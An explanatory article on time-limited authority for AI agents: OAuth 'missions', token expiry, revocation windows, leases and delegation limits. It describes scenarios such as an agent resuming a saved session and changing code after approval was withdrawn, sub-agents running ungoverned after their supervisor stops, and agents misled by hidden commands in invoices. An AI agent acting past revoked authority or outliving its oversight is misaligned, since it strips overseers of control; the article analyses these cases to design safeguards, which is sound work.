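# Time-limited authority for AI agents, and how control returns to people

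## What does it mean to limit an AI agent's authority in time?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over several steps, using tools to read files, query databases, send messages or change records. Each step requires authority, which is whatever the systems it uses permit it to do. Time-limited authority has a built-in end, so that permission given for one piece of work does not outlast that work. Employers have long put end dates on contractors' badges and temporary accounts. Time limits are more pressing for agents because an agent can keep using its access for hours or weeks with nobody watching, and because the software that checks its requests usually has no record of the job the access was given for.

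### An agent that reconciles invoices

*Mission-Bound Authorization for OAuth 2.0* (McGuinness, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reconciles third-quarter invoices in a company's accounting system. A user approves the task on 15 October 2026, and the approval ends on 31 December 2026. Until then, the agent may read invoices issued between 1 July and 30 September and write journal entries (the bookkeeping lines that adjust an account) of up to $500 each. McGuinness calls the record of such a task a mission. It contains a description of the task, the authority the task needs, the approver's identity, an end date and a current state. The mission is not yet a standard. McGuinness proposes it in an individual Internet-Draft, a working paper submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards.

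The rest of the vocabulary comes from OAuth, an older protocol behind many of the screens that ask whether an app may use someone's calendar. *OAuth 2.0* (Hardt, 2012) set it out as a standard. An authorization server records approvals and issues digital credentials. A resource server, here the accounting system, checks a credential before giving access to the data it holds or performing an action. The agent presents a short-lived credential, called an access token, with each request. A refresh token lasts longer, but the agent can use it only to obtain new access tokens. *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (IETF, 2021) keeps the same roles.

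In the invoice case, the agent sends the authorization server a description of the task, including the systems it needs and an end date. The server works out a specific list of permissions and shows it to the user, who must see the permissions themselves and not only the stated goal. Once the user consents, the server records the mission and issues tokens. The accounting system reads the permitted actions from each access token, so it doesn't need to contact the authorization server. When an access token expires, after five minutes in McGuinness's example, the agent presents its refresh token, and the server checks that the mission is still active before issuing another access token.

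### Authority, capability and instructions

Authority is separate from capability. The invoice agent may be able to compose a journal entry for $50,000, but the accounting system will reject it. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) adds that an agent can have both the skill and the permission for a task and still know too little to judge which other agents it could trust with part of it. Working on authority first is also practical because, according to *Overlaying Governance* (2026), it is easier to constrain the resources an agent can reach than to constrain everything it might do.

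An agent's instructions are also distinct from its authority. The goal in the invoice mission reads "Reconcile Q3 invoices and post adjustments under $500", but only the list of permissions grants the agent authority. The two differ slightly. The list sets a ceiling of $500.00, so an entry for exactly $500 would break the instruction but, on the ordinary reading of a ceiling, pass the check. Likewise, a message telling the agent to stop on Friday does not change its permissions.

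The separation helps when an agent reads hostile text, such as an invoice with a hidden command, because the command cannot enlarge a mission that a person has already approved. The command can still misdirect the agent within the agent's existing authority, and McGuinness concedes in *the mission model* that an agent with a well-formed mission may drift, hallucinate or be misled by such an attack. Time limits share this weakness, since they shorten the period in which an agent can misuse its authority but do not improve its conduct during that period.

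### Four ways to bound authority

**Authority can end on a fixed date.** The person who approves the task sets the date, which *Overlaying Governance* classes as temporal delegation. The authority then expires without anyone having to remember to act or any message having to arrive. But the approver has to guess how long the work will take. If the invoice agent finishes on 20 November, it keeps access to the accounts for nearly six weeks after it stops needing it. If the date is too early, the agent loses access in the middle of the work, and *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that the system may then ask for fresh approval without reconstructing what the access was for.

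**By the end of the task.** Authority ends when the task or subtask that justified it closes. *Lingering Authority* (2026) follows a coding agent that has to carry an optional timeout setting from one source file into another. The agent starts with access to the first file and its test. It gets access to the second file only when the work reaches the boundary between the two, and a request for that file after the subtask has closed is refused. This kind of limit requires a way to establish that the work is finished, and the invoice mission has none. The mission lists success criteria for people to read, among them that all third-quarter invoices are reconciled, but McGuinness bars the server from using them to grant or withhold authority. Unless somebody revokes the mission in November, it stays active until the end of December.

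Some authority, often called a lease, lapses unless someone or something renews it at intervals. Short-lived tokens look like leases because the agent must return to the issuer for every refresh, but McGuinness adds that this happens whether or not the issuer re-checks anything. If renewal is automatic, the agent just gets a new fifteen-minute token when the old one expires. A lease limits an agent only if renewal requires something besides the agent's own request, such as a mission that is still active or a person's confirmation. However, *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* warns that people tire of frequent confirmation prompts and grant broad approvals that the system remembers to be rid of them.

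Authority can be limited **by number of uses**. The invoice mission permits 200 token issuances. Each token lasts five minutes, so using them one after another gives less than seventeen hours of access, and a busy agent would run out long before December. But the count is a poor measure of the harm the agent could do, because it covers tokens rather than journal entries, and the $500 ceiling applies to each entry, with no cap on the total.

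Counting also becomes harder when several agents share a task. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes a task delegated to two purchasing agents, each with permission to buy one item. Each agent can stay within its own limit while the two together exceed the task's overall limit. A retry can also exceed the limit, because a purchase that appeared to time out may have gone through. The paper proposes reserving part of the permitted quantity before each purchase. Checking the remaining quantity and reserving from it must be one indivisible step, so that two agents cannot both claim the last item.

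### Valid tokens, lapsed approval

These limits address cases where an agent can hold valid tokens and stay within its permissions even though the person's approval has lapsed or the reason for it has gone. McGuinness gives the example of a chief financial officer who lets a research agent read confidential financial data to prepare a board presentation. The board approves the draft at 2:00 pm. Five minutes later, the token is still valid, the access rules still allow the agent to read the data, and the monitoring tools find nothing unusual. Each check is correct, but none tests whether the task is finished. Bucci, Caballero and Karp call this "ghost execution" in *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems*, an editor's draft from the Decentralized Identity Foundation. They hold that a grant should be governed by its justification rather than its duration, and treat a finite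 term as a practical control that limits the time available for misuse.

The presentation is a case constructed by an advocate of missions, whereas *When Consent Outlives Context* (2026) provides evidence from real products. It reconstructed how eight production agents handle consent, then tested three agent systems and found that old consent could authorize new actions after its context had changed. Matching requests against the original consent in finer detail reduced this risk but did not remove it, because time still passed between the consent and the action.

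Some uses of an agent don't have this problem. For a single request, or a job that lasts no longer than its token, McGuinness considers a mission needless overhead and recommends ordinary OAuth. The problem grows with the length of the work, and with three behaviors of agent software in particular.

An AI agent can keep working while its user is asleep, on another project or no longer employed by the organization. A person who closes a laptop and goes home ordinarily stops both working and using their access. Systems designed for people could therefore treat presence as a rough sign of continuing consent, but that sign is missing when an agent does the work.

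Agents can also resume after a crash or restart, because the software that runs them saves a session containing the conversation, the files, the queue of pending steps and often the credentials. The session shows where the agent can continue, but whether it is still allowed to is recorded separately, in the mission. McGuinness gives the example of a coding agent that has approval to build a login feature. A reviewer finds a risky change, freezes the branch and withdraws the approval, but the withdrawal reaches only the governance system. The next morning, the session resumes from its saved state and the agent updates the code anyway. Nothing has malfunctioned, since sessions are meant to survive interruptions and the session software does not register that the approval was withdrawn.

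The last habit is passing work to sub-agents. With tokens, delegation can be an explicit step that narrows authority. In the invoice case, the authorization server issues the sub-agent a token only for reading invoices, because the permission to write entries is marked as non-delegable. In a shared session, a sub-agent may inherit its parent's files, connections and credentials simply by being started. No server has issued anything to the sub-agent, so there is no separate grant to revoke.

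### The comparison with a power of attorney

McGuinness compares an agent's authority to a power of attorney, the legal document by which one person (the principal) lets another act for them. Like that authority, a power of attorney has a purpose, a scope and conditions, and it can end while the holder's identity papers remain valid. Nobody can grant more authority than they hold, but companies sometimes break this rule without noticing. For example, a manager who lets an agent process personnel records may be entitled to read those records but not to decide how they are used. Under the Utah Code's *Termination of power of attorney or agent's authority* (2024), the power ends when the document provides for it, when its purpose is accomplished, or when the principal revokes it or dies. The principal's incapacity also ends it, unless the power is a durable one.

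Legal and technical limits differ in how the end of authority takes effect. In law, it depends on what people know. Under the Utah Code (2024), termination does not take effect against an agent or anyone else who acts in good faith without actual knowledge of it, and what they do generally binds the principal. A comment in the Colorado Code (2021) cites the related rule that ending an agent's actual authority does not by itself end its apparent authority, meaning the authority that outsiders reasonably take it to have. An accounting system that accepts an unexpired token after a revocation is in much the same position as such an outsider. The law protects the outsider and leaves the principal with the consequences, whereas a technical limit is meant to make the accounting system refuse the token. Bucci and colleagues write that a person who loses authority in the middle of a task stops, while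 an AI agent does not. The good-faith rule suggests that this overstates the difference, since a person may keep acting until they learn that their authority has ended. Accountability is the firmer difference because, as Bucci and colleagues also note, only the person or institution behind an AI agent can face sanctions.

Two of the legal defaults also transfer poorly to AI agents. Under Utah law, an agent's authority does not lapse with time unless the document provides otherwise, whereas a lease expires at the end of its term. The death or incapacity of the person who granted authority can end or suspend it in law, but does not affect an ordinary token, which carries no information about that person's condition. Bucci and colleagues want systems to check, when the agent acts, whether the person can still endorse the grant, but they leave open who would be entitled to decide.

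### Ending authority, stopping software, regaining control

"Shutting the agent off" can refer to any of three events, and each can happen without the others.

The invoice agent's authority ends on 31 December, when the authorization server stops issuing it tokens. The software may still be running, with its memory, queue and half-finished work intact. In McGuinness's design, the session then stays "recoverable but inert". When a person revokes authority early, the system has to stop issuing new tokens, cancel those already issued, clear queued operations and interrupt calls in progress. If it only stops issuing new tokens, the existing tokens, queued operations and calls in progress stay active for a while.

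An agent's authority can also remain in force after its software stops. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a case in which someone terminates a supervising agent, but the sub-agents it launched keep running, unseen and ungoverned. Terminating the supervising agent does not cancel any credentials the sub-agents hold.

Neither event puts a person in control of the work. Journal entries that the agent has posted stay in the ledger. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* observes that revocation cannot recall information that has already reached a recipient. If a request to post an entry timed out, the entry may or may not be in the ledger. A person regains control of the reconciliation only when they know which invoices are settled and which entries are in doubt, and have the access to correct them.

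## How does an expiry date stop an agent?

The accounting system enforces an agent's expiry date by rejecting its expired token, and the authorization server enforces it by not issuing another. The date doesn't change the agent's software, so the agent may keep making requests, but they fail.

### From issue to refusal

The example token in McGuinness's draft starts at 08:00:00 UTC on 21 December 2026 and expires at 08:05:00. The authorization server writes both times into the token with the permissions and signs the whole token, so changing the expiry invalidates the signature. The server's reply also gives the token's lifetime, 300 seconds, so the agent can request its next token before this one expires.

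When a request arrives, the accounting system verifies the signature, compares the expiry with its own clock and applies the permissions. It doesn't call the authorization server, which keeps the check fast but means it can't detect that somebody has revoked the mission.

To continue past 08:05, the agent has to use its refresh token to get a new token. The authorization server identifies the mission from the refresh token and ignores any mission number the agent supplies. It checks the mission and issues the new token in one indivisible step, so a revocation recorded before that step always blocks the new token. Once the mission has ended, the server returns an error and the agent can get no more tokens under it.

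McGuinness requires every token to expire no later than its mission's planned end. Refusing refreshes would not ensure this, because a token issued two minutes before the end with the normal five-minute lifetime would run three minutes past it. Instead, a token issued at time *t* with normal lifetime *L* expires at the earlier of *t* + *L* and *E*, the end of the mission, so the token in this example lasts only two minutes. All tokens still valid at the planned end expire at that moment.

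### The residual window

Revocation may not stop an agent immediately. Suppose the user withdraws approval at 08:00:10. The authorization server will refuse the next refresh, but the token it issued at 08:00:00 still works until 08:05:00. This leaves a residual window of 290 seconds between the revocation and the expiry of the last token issued. If the agent refreshes only when its token runs out, and the revocation is equally likely to come at any moment, the window averages 150 seconds.

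Software can do a lot in that time. At two calls a second, an agent can make 600 calls in the full 300 seconds. If an invoice agent used every call to post a $500 entry, it would post $300,000 in all. This is a worst case, because real reconciliation is mostly reading, but the agent's permissions allow it.

Shorter-lived tokens shrink the window but must be issued more often. The figures below assume an agent that works for 30 days without a break.

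| Token lifetime | Issuances in 30 days | Longest residual window | Calls in that window, at two a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 43,200 | 60 seconds | 120 |
| 5 minutes | 8,640 | 300 seconds | 600 |
| 1 hour | 720 | 3,600 seconds | 7,200 |

The number of tokens an agent needs also depends on how many systems it uses. McGuinness recommends a separate token for each resource server, so that a token obtained for one system doesn't work on another. An agent that works in five systems continuously for 30 days would then need 43,200 five-minute tokens.

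The draft also has an optional way to cut the window without shortening the tokens. The accounting system can check a token with the authorization server before acting on it, and the server confirms the token only if both it and the mission are still valid. A revocation then takes effect at the next request. But at two calls a second, this means 5,184,000 queries in 30 days, compared with 8,640 refreshes, and the authorization server must be reachable at every call for the agent to work. A compromise is to check only the actions that matter most. For journal entries, McGuinness suggests a separate check of the mission's current state just before the write, so that reads rely only on the token.

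Even a query before every action leaves a small gap, because a revocation can arrive just after the check passes. Bucci and colleagues call this race between revocation and use unavoidable. They ask that systems require the current state of an authority before acting, rather than assume that the earlier state still holds.

### Leases

The choice between checking every time and trusting for a while is much older than OAuth. *Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) addresses it in shared file systems, where a workstation keeps local copies of files and must stop using a copy once someone changes the original. The paper defines a lease as a contract that gives its holder specified rights over property for a limited period. While a workstation holds a lease on a file, the file server blocks changes to that file unless the workstation approves them.

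Their example is a workstation with a ten-second lease on the typesetting program LaTeX. If the user runs the program again after five seconds, the workstation uses its local copy without contacting the server. After ten seconds, it has to check with the server first. When somebody tries to install a new version of LaTeX, the server requests approval from every workstation with a current lease. If a workstation has crashed or can't be reached over the network, the server waits at most ten seconds for its lease to expire, then installs the new version.

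Revocation can fail because it depends on a message, and messages get lost. In the later version of the Andrew file system, which Gray and Cheriton use for comparison, the server notified workstations when a file changed. If it couldn't reach one, it let the change go ahead, and that workstation might keep using the old data. Andrew limited the damage by having workstations poll the server every ten minutes. A lease needs no such message because both sides know in advance when it ends. The server can tell from its own clock that the holder's right has expired, even without hearing from the holder.

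An access token has the same advantage, and its expiry also works when the agent doesn't cooperate, because the accounting system checks whether the token has expired. Gray and Cheriton's leases rely on the workstation to stop using its copy when the lease ends, so their guarantee covers crashes and lost messages but not a workstation that breaks the rules.

A known expiry time also helps an operator who revokes a mission early. The operator may not be able to tell whether the agent is still posting entries, but can be sure that none of its five-minute tokens will work 300 seconds later. They can wait that long before relying on the ledger, just as the file server waits before it installs a new version. After that, the operator no longer needs to track the revoked tokens, which is part of what Bucci and colleagues mean when they write that finite duration reduces the burden of tracking revocations.

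### What expiry costs

The obvious cost is renewal traffic. Gray and Cheriton model a server with *N* workstations, each of which reads a file *R* times a second. If *t* is the time for which a lease is usable at the workstation, the server handles

2*NR* / (1 + *Rt*)

renewal messages a second. The 2 counts a request and its reply. The denominator is the number of reads that one renewal covers, namely the read that prompted it and the *Rt* reads that follow while the lease lasts.

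In the V distributed system, a workstation made 0.864 reads a second. A ten-second lease cut the checking traffic to a tenth of what checking on every read would have produced, and total server traffic was only 4.5% higher than with leases that never expire. Longer leases could therefore reduce traffic only slightly further. The measurements came from a single workstation recompiling one program, so they are weak evidence for other workloads, but the diminishing savings from longer leases follow from the formula.

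The same reasoning favors short-lived tokens for busy agents. An agent making two calls a second refreshes a five-minute token about once every 600 calls, and an hour-long token about once every 7,200. Refreshes are a tiny share of the traffic in both cases, so server load is a weak argument for the longer token. An agent that calls only once every ten minutes needs a new five-minute token for each call, which saves no work over having the server check every request.

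Grouping renewals also saves messages. Gray and Cheriton recommend that a workstation renew all its leases together. In *Using Leases to Support Server-Driven Consistency in Large-Scale Systems*, Yin, Alvisi and colleagues later simulated grouped "volume leases" on a record of web accesses and found that they could cut message traffic at servers by 40%. Using separate tokens for separate systems loses some of this saving but limits the damage if a token is stolen.

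Expiry also depends on accurate clocks. In the file system, a fast server clock or a slow workstation clock is dangerous because the server may treat a lease as finished while the workstation is still using it. The opposite errors only produce extra messages. For access tokens, the accounting system's clock is the one that matters. If it is 60 seconds behind, the system accepts a 300-second token for 360 seconds, and if it is 60 seconds ahead, the system refuses the token after 240 seconds and the agent has to refresh early.

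A slow clock at the authorization server does little harm at the end of a mission if the system receiving its tokens has a correct clock. A server whose clock is a minute slow would keep issuing tokens for a minute after the mission ended. But no token may outlive its mission, so those tokens would already have expired, and an accounting system with a correct clock would reject them.

Finally, an agent can lose its access without anyone deciding to remove it. If the authorization server goes down, agents keep working until their tokens expire and then stop, even if their missions are sound. During a ten-minute outage, an agent on five-minute tokens loses between five and ten minutes of work. An agent on hour-long tokens has a five-in-six chance of working through the outage uninterrupted. This is the best argument for longer tokens, but it conflicts with the case for a short residual window.

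Bucci and colleagues observe that most systems continue when they cannot complete an authorization check. They want refusal to be the default, with deliberate exceptions for emergency access, safety-critical systems and other cases where stopping would do more harm than continuing. Expiry produces refusal without further design, but somebody has to plan the exceptions.

Recovery from an outage takes time too. Gray and Cheriton point out that a file server must honor the leases it granted before a crash, even if it has lost its list of them. The simplest method is to store the length of the longest lease it ever granted and, after a crash, delay all changes for that long. An operator whose authorization server has lost its records could similarly wait out the longest token lifetime before assuming that no old token is in use. The wait would be five minutes with five-minute tokens and an hour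 with hour-long ones.

### Time limits for sub-agents

An end date on the first agent's authority is worth little if that agent can hand the authority to another with a later date. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, rules this out. The architecture puts a time limit on each permission separately, so an agent could lose the right to post entries in November and still read invoices in December. If τᵢ is the limit on a permission at one step in a chain of delegation, the limit at the next step must satisfy

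τᵢ₊₁ ≤ τᵢ

A sub-agent may receive less time than its parent but never more.

This rule stops an agent from delegating access that outlasts its own. Without it, an agent whose access ends at 17:00 could start a sub-agent at 16:55 and give it eight hours, until 00:55. At 00:50 the sub-agent could delegate the permission back to the first agent for another eight hours, and the two could keep renewing it indefinitely. Under the rule, both agents' access ends by 17:00.

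The inequality has to compare end times. Tallam calls τ a "time-to-live", which often means a duration, but comparing durations would let a sub-agent's authority outlast its parent's. If a parent receives 60 minutes at 09:00 and passes on 60 minutes at 09:50, the durations satisfy the inequality, but the sub-agent's limit falls at 10:50, fifty minutes after the parent's.

The architecture has a second safeguard that catches this case. Before each action, the system deletes expired permissions from the set held at every step of the chain, and then allows only what remains in all of the sets:

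K\* = K₀ ∩ K₁ ∩ … ∩ Kₙ

Here K₀ is the set of permissions held by the person or system that started the chain, and Kₙ is the set held by the agent now asking to act. When the parent's permission lapses at 10:00, it drops out of the intersection and the sub-agent loses it too. Whoever delegates signs the delegation, including its time limit, so a sub-agent cannot extend its own term undetected.

According to Tallam, ordinary OAuth does not guarantee any of this. In a token exchange, where one party trades a token for another, the client requests the permissions it wants and may receive more than an intermediary in the chain held. McGuinness's draft closes this gap by requiring a delegated token to carry a subset of the delegating token's permissions. The new token must also expire by the end of the mission, but it can outlast the parent's current token. If a sub-agent receives a 300-second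 token ten seconds before its parent's expires, the sub-agent's token will last 290 seconds longer than the parent's.

This matters little while the mission is active, since the parent can refresh as well. After a revocation, the window is still at most one token lifetime, because the authorization server refuses new delegations along with everything else. But delegation increases the amount of work that fits into the window. Ten sub-agents making two calls a second each can make 6,000 calls in 300 seconds. The draft's depth limit caps the number of levels in a chain but doesn't limit the number of sub-agents at one level. An operator has to restrict that number by listing who may receive the authority or by capping issuances.

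Tallam tested the part of the architecture that makes these decisions. Authority narrowed as intended in every trial, and each decision took less than ten microseconds, so delay is no reason to leave the rule out. Tallam supports the broader guarantees with structural argument but no formal proof, and the full architecture has not yet been tested on a benchmark with live agents.

### Tokens that renew themselves

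If the authorization server requires only a valid refresh token, expiry doesn't stop an agent that renews its access token automatically. Over a 30-day month, the agent would go through 8,640 five-minute tokens and have the same access as with one month-long token. The short lifetime still limits a thief, who can use a stolen access token for at most five minutes.

When the refresh depends on the mission, the authority can stop at any of the 8,640 issuances. The refresh token needs protection because a thief could use it to get new access tokens until the mission ends. McGuinness requires operators either to bind the refresh token to a cryptographic key that the agent holds or to replace it at every use.

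Tallam's architecture forbids open-ended delegation and does not let the agent renew its own permission. For long tasks, a controller renews the permission at intervals and records each renewal in the audit log. This is an improvement only if the controller sometimes refuses to renew.

The mission check would be almost meaningless if a single mission covered everything an agent might do in a year, so McGuinness recommends a narrow mission for each task.

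The agent may also have another way in. The same authorization server may issue ordinary tokens with the same permissions that belong to no mission. An agent that holds one can keep reading invoices after 31 December, because the end of the mission does not affect that token. McGuinness lets operators configure the accounting system to reject any token without a mission attached. Operators who place a system under missions must also stop issuing other tokens for it, apart from documented exceptions. Passwords and permanent access keys need the same treatment if the accounting system accepts them, since an agent that has one does not need a token.

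## What states can a mission pass through, and who changes them?

When an agent asks for a new token, the authorization server checks one field in the mission record, the state. In the July 2026 draft, McGuinness gives this field three possible values. A mission becomes active when a person approves it, revoked if someone withdraws it early, and expired if it reaches its end date. The server issues tokens only while the mission is active.

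The revoked and expired states are final, so a user who revokes a mission by mistake has to approve a new one. The state is the only part of the record that can change. The description, permissions and end date stay as the user approved them, and giving the agent wider authority requires a new mission with its own approval.

### Who approves and revokes a mission

One accountable person approves each mission, either the person the agent works for or someone else, such as an administrator. A company that wants two approvals has to collect the second outside the protocol. If the approver declines, the server returns an error and creates no mission, so a refused request needs no mission state.

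If the approver agrees, the server records the mission as active and issues a one-time code that the agent exchanges for its first tokens. If the agent crashes before using the code, the mission stays active but nobody can obtain a token under it. McGuinness recommends that the server revoke such a mission or let it expire.

The person the agent works for, the approver or an administrator can revoke a mission, and a policy can revoke one automatically. Operators must let these people revoke a mission without any of the agent's tokens, because someone trying to stop an agent will rarely hold them.

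The agent isn't on this list, but it may be able to revoke its mission indirectly. OAuth lets software revoke its own tokens, and an operator may choose to treat revoking a refresh token as revoking the mission. McGuinness requires operators to document that choice if it applies to routine token revocation, which could otherwise end a task that somebody still wants done.

The draft sets no standard format for revocation requests because McGuinness regards revocation as an internal matter between an organization and its own server. An organization that uses authorization servers from several vendors may therefore need a different request format for each.

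Other specifications may add states, so every system that reads a state must treat any value except "active" as inactive, even a value it doesn't recognize. A server that refused only missions marked "revoked" or "expired" would keep issuing tokens to one marked "suspended" until someone updated its check. At an OAuth working group meeting about status lists for credentials, one participant similarly recommended that zero always mean "OK" and any higher number a problem, in case software reads a list outside its original context, according to minutes published by the IETF (2025).

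### Suspension and completion

With only three states, nobody can pause a mission or record that it succeeded. If the user in the invoice example revokes the mission on 20 November because the agent has finished, the mission ends in the same state as if the user had caught the agent posting false entries. McGuinness leaves both functions to an optional companion specification, Mission Status, which adds a suspended state and operations to suspend, resume and complete a mission. A state for missions awaiting a person's approval remains future work.

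*Mission-Bound OAuth*, an architecture proposal by McGuinness that preceded the Internet-Draft, had suspension and completion built in. Its five states are active, suspended, completed, revoked and expired. Each inactive state has its own error code because the agent's software should respond to each differently. If the mission is suspended, the software should halt and wait for a signal before trying again. If the mission is completed, the software has nothing left to do. If the mission is revoked or expired, the software should stop, and any further work needs a new mission.

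The July draft uses a less informative error. When an agent tries to refresh under a revoked or expired mission, the server returns OAuth's general error for an invalid grant, which also covers an ordinary expired refresh token. If a server used the same error for a suspended mission, an agent might discard a refresh token that would have worked again once the suspension ended.

The five-state proposal also lets outside events end a mission. When the mission is approved, it can name a trusted source, such as a ticketing system, and the authorization server ends the mission when that source reports that the task is closed or the project canceled. Such messages can arrive late, arrive twice or come from an impostor. McGuinness therefore wants the server to ignore unregistered sources and repeated messages, and never to let a delayed "reopened" message revive a mission that someone has revoked.

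The proposal's default for ended login sessions is less convincing. When a user's session ends, even by an ordinary logout, the server suspends the missions the user delegated from that session. This gives the agent's software a chance to wind down cleanly, but a user who logs out at the end of the day would also halt an agent meant to work overnight. McGuinness leaves the final rule to each deployment, and an operator could reasonably suspend missions only when a security team has cut off the session.

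McGuinness's seven-state version, in *The Mission Is the Missing Abstraction*, adds "pending approval" and "rejected". In this version, an administrator or a risk signal can suspend a mission. To complete a mission, the agent usually reports that the task is done, and the server has to confirm it.

### Two states in AAuth

AAuth is an authorization protocol for agents that does not extend OAuth. *AAuth Protocol* (Hardt, 2026) gives missions two states, active and terminated. A "person server", which represents the user, holds the mission and evaluates the agent's requests against it.

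The agent starts by proposing a mission in ordinary language. Hardt's example is a trip to Japan for two adults on a budget of about $5,000, with an instruction to propose an itinerary before booking. The person server or the user can question the agent and edit the description before approving it. In the example, the approved mission lets the agent search the web without asking each time, but the list of pre-approved tools omits the flight and hotel booking tools the agent proposed.

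To finish, the agent sends the person server a summary of what it has done. The person server terminates the mission if the user accepts the summary, and the mission stays active if the user has further questions. Hardt expects most missions to end with an accepted summary and leaves revocation and administrative controls to a companion specification. In April, *AAuth Mission* (Hardt, 2026) set out a separate draft on mission lifecycle management and an administrative interface.

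After termination, the person server must reject any request under the mission, and the agent must stop acting on it. But the agent's tokens for other services can last up to an hour, and a service that checks only the token may accept it until it expires, unless someone revokes it separately. With five-minute tokens, this gap would last at most five minutes.

Surprisingly for a protocol about bounded tasks, AAuth also sets no date on which a mission must end. The fields Hardt lists for an approved mission include the time of approval but no end date. The description could mention a deadline, and each token has its own expiry, but an agent that never reports completion could leave its mission active indefinitely.

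AAuth is an individual proposal too, and Internet-Drafts expire after six months unless their authors update them. Hardt's June version expires on 17 December 2026 and McGuinness's July draft on 7 January 2027. Sato's draft for another kind of agent credential includes a field that can point to one of McGuinness's missions, which is a sign of interest but not a working implementation.

### What each extra state costs

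The designs record the same situations differently:

| Situation | OAuth Mission draft | Five-state version | Seven-state version | AAuth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting for approval | No mission yet | No mission yet | Pending approval | No mission yet |
| Approver declined | No mission | No mission | Rejected | No mission |
| In progress | Active | Active | Active | Active |
| Paused | Only with the companion | Suspended | Suspended | No such state |
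| Finished | Only with the companion | Completed | Completed | Terminated |
| Withdrawn early | Revoked | Revoked | Revoked | Terminated |
| Past its end date | Expired | Expired | Expired | No end date |

Two states are enough to stop an agent, because the state only has to determine whether the server grants the agent's next request. The additional states help people and software decide what to do afterwards. An auditor would have to read a terminated AAuth mission's log to find out whether the task succeeded or somebody stopped it.

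Suspension is the most burdensome addition because only it lets an inactive mission become active again. Whoever can resume a mission can restore the agent's access without a new approval, so operators have to protect the resume command as carefully as the approval. At the January 2025 meeting, according to the IETF minutes, a participant pointed out that public-key certificates also have a suspended status and said many enterprise systems avoid it because it is too complex.

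Refresh tokens are one source of that complexity. In the five-state proposal, the server invalidates all of a mission's refresh tokens when it suspends the mission, so an agent needs a new one before it can resume. The July draft only requires the server to refuse to issue new tokens while the mission is inactive. The old refresh token could work again after the mission resumes, which is more convenient for the agent, but anyone who stole the token during the pause could also use it.

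Each state also adds transitions that somebody has to define and test. The July draft has three transitions, including the initial approval, while the seven-state version has eleven. Even so, the diagram in McGuinness's essay has no path from suspended to completed. Suppose a reviewer finds during a pause that the agent had already reconciled every invoice. They must either resume the mission to complete it, which briefly lets the agent obtain tokens again, or revoke it and lose the record that it succeeded.

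Completion is easier to add because it is final, so an error cannot restore access. The server does need some way to confirm that the work is done. "Pending approval" and "rejected" record requests that never became missions, but adding them means storing those requests and deciding when they lapse.

AAuth has no pause state, so it avoids the problems of suspension. A user who wants to pause a mission can terminate it and approve another later. This is inconvenient when an administrator only wants an hour to check a figure, but it may be better after a suspected attack, because a person has to reconsider the task before the agent gets any access.

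This difference makes the systems harder to connect. McGuinness proposes mapping the seven states onto AAuth's two, with an additional signal for the precise state, but suspension fits neither. If the person server reports a paused mission as terminated, the agent should abandon it permanently. If it reports the mission as active, software that ignores the additional signal will let the agent continue.

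### The invoice mission from approval to completion

Suppose the company runs the July draft with its optional companion. The user approves the invoice mission at 14:32:11 UTC on 15 October 2026, and the server records it as active. The accounting system can either rely on the agent's tokens alone or send a token to the authorization server to check it. In the second case, the reply includes the authority's active status, the permissions that apply to the accounting system, and the mission's identifier and state. The accounting system must still check that the agent holds the cryptographic key bound to the token, because the authorization server doesn't test this.

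At 10:00 on 2 November, an administrator notices duplicate adjustments and suspends the mission. The authorization server immediately stops issuing tokens. If the accounting system relies on tokens alone, it keeps accepting the agent's last token until it expires, by 10:05 at the latest. If it checks with the authorization server, the response shows that the authority is inactive and the mission is suspended. An older accounting system that doesn't recognize "suspended" must also refuse the agent's request.

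McGuinness warns that agents would abandon missions that are only on hold if a system treated every inactive reply as a revocation. The same proposal requires systems to refuse requests when they cannot reach the authorization server, and lets them reuse a saved "active" reply only for a period set by the operator. If a mission stops being active at 10:00, a system that saves replies for two minutes could keep accepting the agent until 10:02.

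Once the agent's last token has expired, a query about that token no longer returns information about the mission, only that the token is inactive. From 10:05 onward, the accounting system therefore cannot use the old token to find out whether someone has suspended, revoked or already resumed the mission. The companion specification provides a lookup by mission identifier for this purpose.

At 09:00 on 4 November, the approver resumes the mission after checking the duplicates. McGuinness's five-state proposal allows the approver, among others, to suspend, resume and revoke a mission. The agent gets a new token, and the accounting system again receives "active" when it checks the mission's status. The end date is still 31 December, so the pause has used up nearly two days of the mission. If a three-day suspension had begun on 30 December, the mission would have expired without resuming.

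On 20 November, the agent reports that it has reconciled every invoice, the authorization server confirms this, and the mission's state changes to "completed". The accounting system can check this using any token issued in the last few minutes. Without the companion, the mission would stay active until 31 December unless the user revoked it. The accounting system would probably never receive the state "expired", because no access token outlasts the mission and the server's reply about an expired token omits the mission.

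### Credential states and execution states

A token has its own state, which can be valid, expired or individually revoked. Revoking one access token leaves the mission active, so the agent can use its refresh token to get another. McGuinness argues in *Mission-Bound OAuth Profile* that revoking a token or a grant does not give the underlying task a lifecycle that somebody can suspend or complete.

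The agent's registration as a piece of software can also have states, and *Registration Lifecycle and Continuous Signalling for OAuth Clients* (Canning, 2026) proposes four: unregistered, unmanaged, managed and suspended. This suspension applies to the software as a client of the authorization server, so a company would suspend the invoice agent's registration if it distrusted the agent altogether. If it had doubts about only one reconciliation, it would suspend that mission and leave the agent's other missions alone.

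Execution states describe the progress of the work. The Model Context Protocol connects agents to tools, and the Agent2Agent protocol lets agents pass work to one another. Both let software follow a long task through statuses such as working, waiting for input, completed or failed. These statuses do not grant or remove authority.

A task's state can easily differ from its mission's state. If the invoice agent is waiting for a person to explain a missing receipt, its task has stopped but its mission is still active, so the agent can keep refreshing its tokens all weekend. If the agent crashes, the task may have failed while the mission remains available for another attempt. McGuinness notes that one mission can outlast several plans and attempts. Similarly, the mission's state doesn't change when a sub-agent marks its share of the invoices as completed.

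The reverse mismatch, in which the agent's software keeps working after a revocation, is more dangerous. McGuinness therefore wants that software to receive mission state changes and be able to pause, unwind or stop.

### What an active mission does not check

An agent can take actions that aren't sensible while its mission is active. The invoice agent, for example, could post the same $500 adjustment forty times without exceeding its permissions. McGuinness thinks checking the mission's state is enough for low-risk work with narrow permissions and short-lived tokens. For agents that take consequential actions on their own, the draft calls for a separate layer that evaluates each action before it happens.

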